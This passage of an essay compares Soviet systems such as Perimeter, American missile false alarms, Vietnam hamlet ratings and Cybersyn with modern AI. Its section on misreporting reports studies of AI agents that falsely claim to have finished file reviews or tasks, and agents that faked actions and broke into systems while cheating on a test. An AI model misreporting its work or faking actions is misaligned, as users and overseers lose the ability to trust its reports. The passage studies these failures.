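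The test showed that the order could get through, but it could not show how the sensors would behave in a nuclear war or what officers would do when they believed their government and probably their families were dead.

Perimeter also removed missile crews from the process, since the combat missiles could receive the order directly and launch without their help. Those crews had shown their value in the mid-1970s, when a technical fault sent a combat alert order to about thirty command centres of the missile forces. Podvig reports that only one obeyed, because officers in the others realised that the order was a mistake. Under Perimeter, no crew at the missile would be needed to carry out the order, so the officers in the bunker had to provide all the judgment.

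### Whether a person had to decide

The disagreement over Perimeter is partly about what "automatic" means. In the 1968 lecture's terms, a system is "automated" rather than "automatic" if a person makes the decision. Perimeter launched missiles automatically once it had an order, but there is dispute about whether a person or a machine gave that order.

In Blair's account, the machinery detected the explosions and the loss of contact, and then formed the launch order itself. A small team had to be present only for "certain mechanical procedures". He based this on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed important details. Hoffman agrees that there was a crew, but says the crew made the decision to launch. He adds that Soviet planners drew up a crewless version and dropped it as too risky.

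People interviewed for the Pentagon study disagreed about whether the Soviet military had an automatic launch trigger. Surikov said he and his staff had designed one that would launch the command rockets when sensors detected an attack and the leaders were dead or out of contact. His superiors approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, rejected it, and it "was never realized". Andrian Danilevich, a retired General Staff officer, said the military had stopped work on such a trigger because it was too dangerous and unreliable. But Burr and Savranskaya note that several people in the same study said the trigger existed and that leaders would switch it on in a crisis. One of them was Vitalii Kataev, a former defence official. According to Rijmenants's (2010) summary of his interview, once the leaders removed a block, the sensors could launch a command rocket without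 further orders.

Surikov said that Akhromeev had rejected the trigger on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin of the missile forces. Yet the interviewer, John Hines, noted that Korobushin was the first to tell him the system existed. People may have used the name "Dead Hand" for the command rockets, the sensor trigger, or both, which would explain some of the contradictions in the evidence.

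The best evidence that Perimeter was not fully automatic is a 1985 internal paper by Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Central Committee's department for military industry. *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (Podvig, 2006) quotes his complaint that a proposal for "a fully automated retaliatory strike system", which the top command would activate in a crisis, had not received proper attention. Perimeter entered service in 1985. Belyakov is unlikely to have asked for such a system if Perimeter already was one, and a man in his post should have known.

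The document does not show whether somebody built an automatic trigger later. Podvig concludes from the Soviet documents that the system never operated with one, but he also says that outsiders do not know how much freedom the officers had.

Even if Perimeter's crew existed, its freedom to decide whether to launch matters. Beudot quotes Valery Yarynich, an officer who helped to design Perimeter, who called the crew a "last layer of sanity". Yarynich thought they might refuse to launch because there would be no point once half the world was in ruins. Hoffman worried that officers who had practised the checklist often enough would simply push the button. The false alert of the mid-1970s gives Yarynich some support, because most officers did not follow an order they distrusted. But those officers could telephone to ask whether the order was real, while Perimeter's crew would have to decide because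 nobody was answering.

### The argument that Perimeter made war less likely

Perimeter sounds like a way to make nuclear war more likely. Its defenders argue the opposite:

1. Leaders who expect to lose the ability to retaliate have a strong reason to launch before the first warhead lands.
2. They would have to do so within minutes, on the strength of a warning that might be false.
3. Perimeter ensures that retaliation will follow even if the leaders are dead.
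4. So the leaders can afford to wait until they know whether the attack is real.

The first step is open to doubt. Podvig argues that Soviet forces were under little pressure to "use them or lose them", because enough missiles would survive. In one Soviet document, the military expected only about 15 per cent of its mobile launchers to survive an attack, but counted on those to destroy 80 targets in the United States. If so, the danger was that nobody would be left to order the surviving missiles to launch, and Perimeter dealt with that problem. Surikov, who doubted that the missiles or the communications would survive, would have had less reason to wait before launching.

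The argument also depends on what the leaders believed, because a system could calm a leader only if he trusted it, whether or not it would work in a war. No published record shows a Soviet leader deciding to wait because of Perimeter. The system was not yet in service in September 1983, so it played no part in the good outcome then.

Critics object that a system cannot deter an adversary who does not know about it. Belyakov seems to have seen this, because he proposed notifying the adversary when the automatic system was switched on. Secrecy does less to weaken the argument above that Perimeter helped keep Soviet leaders calm, because they knew about it. But an American president tempted to attack Moscow would not have known that the Soviet Union might retaliate even if its leaders were killed. If told, he might not have believed it, since the Soviet Union's 1982 promise not to use nuclear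 weapons first met with considerable scepticism.

False signals are a greater danger. The separate conditions protect against error less than they seem to, because one event could satisfy two of them. If the leaders authorised the post during a crisis and a single warhead then hit Moscow by accident, the sensors would detect a nuclear explosion and the leaders would stop answering. Surviving leaders could have decided that one missile was not worth a war. The crew would know less about what had happened and would have nobody to ask. Blair thought the risk of an accidental launch was impossible to know but clearly rose in a crisis, the only time Perimeter was supposed to be active.

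The leaders could not always take their authority back. They could switch the system off while they had a working line to the post, but if the line went silent, the crew could not tell whether the leaders were dead or had only lost contact. Leaders who had survived in a shelter, or had just agreed to a ceasefire, might be unable to tell the crew, and nobody could recall the missiles after launch.

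The United States had a similar problem. Blair writes that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to retaliate if they lost contact with the national leadership and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. The American system relied less on special machinery than the Soviet one and gave the authority to more people, but a president who had lost contact could not stop them either.

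Perimeter makes everyone safer only if it prevents more mistaken wars than it causes. Suppose that each severe crisis carries a 1 in 100 chance of a convincing false alarm, and that without Perimeter the leaders would launch in response to one in ten such alarms. The risk of a mistaken war would then be 1 in 1,000 per crisis. If Perimeter made the leaders ten times less likely to launch, that risk would fall to 1 in 10,000. In this example, Perimeter's own chance of starting a war by mistake would have to be below 9 in 10,000 per crisis.

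Khromov told Podvig that the designers of the Soviet command system wanted an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. But nobody could measure whether Perimeter met this target.

### Russian statements and pledges of human control

Russian officials have confirmed that Perimeter still exists but have said little about how it works. In December 2011 Sergei Karakaev, the commander of the missile forces, told a Russian newspaper that it was on combat duty. In 2018 General Viktor Yesin, a former chief of staff of those forces, said it had been improved but warned that an enemy's first strike might leave it few missiles to launch. His warning supports Surikov's doubts more than the old assumption that enough missiles would survive.

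Politicians have also used the system as a threat. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, reminded President Donald Trump of the "Dead Hand" while they were trading insults on social media. Trump replied that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move. Medvedev's remark is weaker evidence of the system's condition than of its reputation.

Russia's published doctrine now leaves room for launch on warning. The 2020 version allows nuclear use once Russia has reliable data that ballistic missiles are attacking it or its allies. A 2024 amendment extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other weapons from air or space. Podvig thinks the wording may be meant partly to make an attacker less certain of the response. Russia's geography has not changed, and he sees no strong reason to think the basic procedure has changed. In 2015, the retired Russian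 major general Dvorkin urged the Russian and American presidents to give up launch on warning together (Dvorkin 2015).

Several other governments have promised to keep people in control. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France said they would maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia was not a party to either statement.

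Perimeter would satisfy the promise by Biden and Xi if its crew really made the decision to retaliate, even though they relied on machines to know that the country was under attack and that its leaders were out of reach. The 2022 promise also covers the information that leads to a decision, which was faulty in the 1983 alarm. But it does not define human involvement, so it could be met by an officer who reads a computer's conclusion aloud and can do little to correct it.

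Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, points out that people normally do not know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, so they cannot be certain that its assessment of an attack is correct. Petrov worked on the system's software and could compare the computer's conclusion with the satellite picture, advantages that neither promise guarantees.

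## Do the Soviet cases support lessons about AI?

Writers who draw lessons about AI from Soviet computing usually argue by analogy:

1. A Soviet system failed because it had a certain feature.
2. Institutions that use AI have the same feature.
3. So they risk the same failure.

Soviet directors earned bonuses for the output they reported, and their ministries could rarely check it. The argument that AI poses a similar risk has two premises. The first is that these conditions caused false reporting, and the second is that companies using AI face similar conditions. The first would be wrong if the reports were false for some other reason, or if organisations elsewhere paid people in the same way and got honest figures. The second would be wrong if companies can easily check what AI tells them. Even if both premises are true, the risk could be too small to matter.

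Comparisons with other countries can test the first premise. If a failure also happened in the United States or Chile, it did not require Gosplan or the Soviet Communist Party. If a foreign system had the feature suspected of causing a Soviet failure but worked anyway, that feature was not enough on its own.

### American false alarms

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the American bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles flying towards the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Officers telephoned NORAD, the American and Canadian command that processed the warning data, but NORAD had seen nothing. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and soon screens at the Pentagon's command centre also showed submarine-launched missiles.

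*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report to the Senate, describes how a faulty chip produced false reports of a missile attack. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message in the same format as a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s. NORAD had no display of what it was sending, so its staff could not see the mistake. Officers at the command posts decided within minutes that the data were wrong, because the satellites and radars showed no missiles, the numbers followed no sensible pattern, and the posts were receiving reports of different attacks.

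On 9 November 1979, software that simulated a Soviet attack set off a false alarm. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was about to telephone Carter when he learned that the alarm was false. Less than two years earlier, a Soviet radar commander had caused a similar alarm in Moscow by running his computer in training mode.

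Between January 1979 and June 1980, American officers held 147 conferences, about two a week, on detections of possible threats to North America. Four alarms led to a conference at the next level, which brought in more senior people. Two came from radar or satellite detections of real objects, and two from NORAD's own computers. No alarm reached the level that would have included the president.

False alarms were therefore not unique to the Soviet Union. The American officers also caught the error much as Petrov did, by comparing the computer's conclusion with the data behind it. This supports the lesson that warning systems in general should let people see the sensor data separately. But Hart and Goldwater doubted whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data, and the false alarms could not settle that question.

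The United States also developed military computer systems slowly. The Soviet army waited more than eighteen years for Manevr, and NORAD's computer system took eleven, from 1968 to 1979. Hart and Goldwater partly blamed purchasing rules that treated warning computers like payroll computers. Congress's auditors at GAO disagreed. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, they blamed poor management and an attempt to adapt unsuitable computers, and added that forcing users' needs to fit particular equipment had become "the rule rather than the exception" in American defence computing.

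### Progress reports in Vietnam

In January 1967 the American mission in South Vietnam introduced the Hamlet Evaluation System. Every month, the American adviser in each district rated every hamlet on security, health, schooling and other matters, and a computer in Saigon compiled the results. The advisers, like the factory staff who reported to Soviet ministries, supplied figures about the place where they worked.

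The Army hired outside researchers to check the ratings. For *Hamlet Evaluation System Study*, Pool, Fowler and colleagues (1968) visited forty districts and concluded that advisers were not inflating the ratings. Superiors said they did not grade advisers on whether the ratings rose. Only two advisers had felt pressure from South Vietnamese officials to change a rating, and both said they had resisted it.

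The researchers also made their own ratings, which they could compare with the advisers' in 28 districts. The two agreed in 20. Of the other eight advisers, seven had rated their district too high and one too low:

| Adviser's situation | Too high | Agreed | Too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew some Vietnamese | 1 | 14 | 1 |
| Knew none | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Had a civilian adviser in the district | 0 | 9 | 0 |
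| Had none | 7 | 11 | 1 |
| Rated fewer than 40 hamlets | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Rated 40 to 79 | 4 | 9 | 0 |
| Rated 80 or more | 3 | 2 | 0 |

If errors in either direction were equally likely, at least seven of eight would be too high only about 3.5 per cent of the time. This is some evidence of a bias towards good news, despite the study's conclusion. However, the sample is small, and the researchers' ratings were also opinions.

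Advisers who could not talk to the villagers, or who had too many hamlets to visit, were more likely to be too optimistic. This does not look much like pripiski, since the advisers may have missed the bad news. If so, figures can be too favourable even when nobody gains by inflating them, and removing the bonus would not have made every Soviet report accurate. It would still have removed the motive for the frauds in the party's files, where managers knew the true figures.

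Pool and colleagues warned that as the ratings became more prominent, superiors who knew little about a district might start judging advisers by them. They recommended rewarding advisers for candour instead. At the time, most higher headquarters barely used the ratings. Some officers distrusted them, and some thought this kind of war did not suit "computerization".

### Cybersyn and the ARPANET

In 1971 the government of Salvador Allende, Chile's elected socialist president, was taking over companies faster than it could learn to manage them. Fernando Flores, a young engineer at the state development agency, asked the British cybernetician Stafford Beer for help. Medina's *Project Cybersyn* reports that Beer had available one mainframe computer and 400 telex machines that an earlier government had bought and left in storage. Factories would send production figures by telex, and the computer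 would check them for unusual changes. A preliminary version of the program produced its first results in March 1972, four months after Beer arrived.

That October, truck owners went on strike to bring the economy to a halt. The government used the telex network to find out which roads were open and to send fuel and materials where people needed them most. Beer estimated that the network carried 2,000 messages a day.

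Edwards (2026), in *Networked Information and Industrial Output*, tried to measure how much this helped. The strike cut industrial output by about 9 per cent. Four sectors to which the government gave priority beat his model's predictions by an average of 17 index points. But about one in ten random choices of four sectors from the twenty would show an advantage over the rest at least as large. The priority sectors also tended to have simple supply chains and help from the army, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the telexes. Food and drink, which needed the most coordination, showed no measurable gain from its priority.

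In his notes on Medina's book, which are also called *Project Cybersyn* (2022), Shalizi points out that the government could have managed the strike with telegrams. The computer program played no part. In normal use, its warnings usually came too late to help, so busy managers had little reason to keep sending figures. Beer had wanted the computer to warn a factory first, so that the factory could fix the problem before its superiors heard, but the staff told everyone at once.

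Chile's experience shows that a country with poor equipment could still build a modest national network if someone powerful wanted one. It is much weaker evidence about false reporting, because the coup of September 1973 ended the project before managers had much reason to manipulate the figures. Journalists still connect the project with AI. Schäfer, in *Projekt Cybernetic Synergy*, sees astonishing parallels with today's systems, and Novi magazin's *Cyber-socijalizam i lekcije za eru veštačke inteligencije* ("Cyber-socialism and lessons for the age of artificial intelligence") looks to it for lessons about democratic planning. Shalizi's comparison with a modern dashboard, which tracks figures and flags unusual ones, seems more accurate.

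OGAS is usually contrasted with the ARPANET, the American research network from which the internet grew. The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) began planning it in 1966 and had connected four sites by the end of 1969, less than a year before the Politburo turned Glushkov down. Like the Soviet Defence Ministry, some of the laboratories did not want to share their computers, but ARPA paid for the machines and could insist. Peters attributes the difference between the two countries to American state funding and cooperation among researchers.

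The ARPANET supports Peters's point about the value of a single determined sponsor. But it is a poor test of whether American institutions could have built OGAS, because it linked research computers and did not expose a laboratory's hidden reserves to the people who set its targets. Nobody asked American companies to open their accounts to a federal planner, and they would probably have fought such a demand as hard as the Soviet ministries fought OGAS.

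### Misreporting by AI agents

The second premise depends on what AI systems do now. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files. One task was to decide whether a payments program was ready for release. Each model worked as an agent, meaning it could open files and run commands by itself. The files were small enough for every model to take in. The researchers compared each agent's final report with the record of what it had opened. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen at least one line found only in that file.

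Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9 per cent of 1,140 runs. In those incomplete runs, they falsely claimed a complete review 52.8 per cent of the time, did not mention the gap 27.5 per cent of the time and admitted it in the rest. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 per cent of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had opened every file.

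As in Soviet reporting, claiming to have done the work takes less effort than doing it. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward agents for a convincing report when the grader does not check the work, which would be a case of Goodhart's law. Alternatively, the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did what they claimed, so they never learned the difference between claiming to have done the work and doing it. The study tested neither explanation, but OpenAI has blamed similar false claims by an earlier model, o3, on graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful.

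An agent also differs from a factory director, who knew that his report was false and earned a bonus from it. The study did not try to establish what an agent intends. The agent has the evidence against its claim in its own records, unlike the adviser in Vietnam who had never visited a hamlet. The analogy is weak here because the user can usually read those records too, whereas Gosplan had nothing comparable for a tank factory in Chelyabinsk.

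The protection depends on how accurate the records are. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an independent AI evaluator, of agents that broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. The agents expected someone to inspect their records, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts showed clear signs of faked actions.

Adding a layer of agents did not make reports more honest. In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, the researchers either required an agent to delegate work to other agents or forbade it. Agents that delegated were more likely to have every file opened. But when a delegated review was still incomplete, the report was misleading in 83 to 100 per cent of cases, depending on the model. A ministry that added up its factories' reports without checking them had a similar problem.

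A second party that can check the facts independently may help more. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied customer-service agents that said they had finished a task when the database showed they had not. This happened in 45 per cent of failed airline runs and 47 per cent of failed retail runs, but in only 3 per cent of failed telecom runs, where a simulated customer could check the result. That customer gained nothing from a false claim, whereas the buyer and seller in the Ovruch potato fraud had both wanted the false entry. Advani cautions that telecom was the only setting where the customer could check, so something else about the tasks may explain the difference.

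Using another AI as the inspector worked badly. Given one real success and one false one, the best AI judge would pick out the false one no more than about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages. A much simpler program, trained on word patterns in known cases, reached 83 per cent.

An AI model could in principle read invoices, stock records and bank statements from every factory, which no planner ever saw together. It might have noticed that Ryazan's farms were deep in debt while they claimed record sales. But the file reviews show that an agent with access to every record may still leave some unread and claim to have read them, so the model would also have been a new source of false reports. It would also probably make the same kind of mistake in every factory, so its errors would not cancel out.

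These experiments probably overstate how often agents mislead people in ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues used only five scenarios and made them demanding, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also cite *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), which examined 20,574 real programming sessions. Of the episodes in which an agent went against what its user wanted, 22.58 per cent were inaccurate reports by the agent about its own work. This is not a share of all sessions. Chat logs can also miss things an agent did, so an honest report may sometimes look false.

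### Reliance on automated advice

Governments that promise to keep people in control assume that those people will notice a machine's mistakes. The medical evidence for this assumption is mixed at best. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

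People who rely on AI may also lose the skill they need to disagree with it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help doctors find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one growth 28.4 per cent of the time before the centres introduced it and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so other changes at the centres could have contributed to the fall.

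The Soviet record has little data comparable to these figures. Petrov overruled his computer, but one case cannot show how often other officers would have done the same. An officer who has no time to check a recommended missile target is in much the same position as a hurried radiologist. The experiments support this lesson better than the history does.

For crises, the closest modern counterpart to RYAN is a language model that plays a national leader. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) set three models against one another in simulated nuclear crises. The models bluffed and threatened, and none chose to give way, although they sometimes reduced the level of violence. Nobody can check their choices against a real nuclear war, and the same was true of RYAN's score. But Payne's models made the decisions themselves, whereas RYAN's computer model left them to the Politburo. The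 games also had no equivalent of the KGB officers in London, who sent alarming reports because Moscow had asked for them.

### The case against drawing lessons

A sceptic could accept all these comparisons and still refuse to draw a lesson, because there are only a handful of Soviet systems and each had many features. Suppose that historians compare five failed systems and consider 50 features, each of which had an even chance of being present in any system, failed or not. The chance that a given feature appears in all five is 1 in 32, but the chance that at least one of the 50 does so is about 80 per cent. The historians would therefore probably find a shared feature that looked like a cause of failure, even though it was there by chance.

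Hindsight makes it harder to draw lessons from the Soviet cases. Because the Soviet economy fell behind and the state broke up, people can easily mistake any feature of the Soviet system for a cause of those failures. The Politburo's 1970 decision on OGAS looks short-sighted only if the system would have worked.

Nuclear alarms mislead in the opposite direction, because everyone who studies them knows they ended safely. If each of the four serious American alarms of 1979 and 1980 had carried an even chance of disaster, the world would still have had a one in 16 chance of surviving all four. The chance of disaster was surely far lower, but we think so because of what we know about the procedures, not because nothing happened.

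Weak hardware may also explain some of the failures, since no modern army would have to accept the error rate of Soviet radio. But better machines do not remove every problem of this kind, because the AI agents of 2026 left files unread even though they had ample capacity to read them.

Much of the Soviet evidence comes from people with a stake in how these projects are judged, such as Glushkov and the designers of Perimeter. Archives also hold more records of scandals than of routine successes, such as a payroll computer that worked.

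These objections count strongly against predictions, such as the claim that AI will mislead companies because factories misled Gosplan. They count less against lessons about what to test. The Ovruch fraud is a reason to ask whether the person who checks a report also gains from it, and a company can test this with its own AI agents in a few weeks. Nobody can run such a trial for a nuclear attack, so lessons about missile warning have to rely on exercises and the few alarms that have happened.
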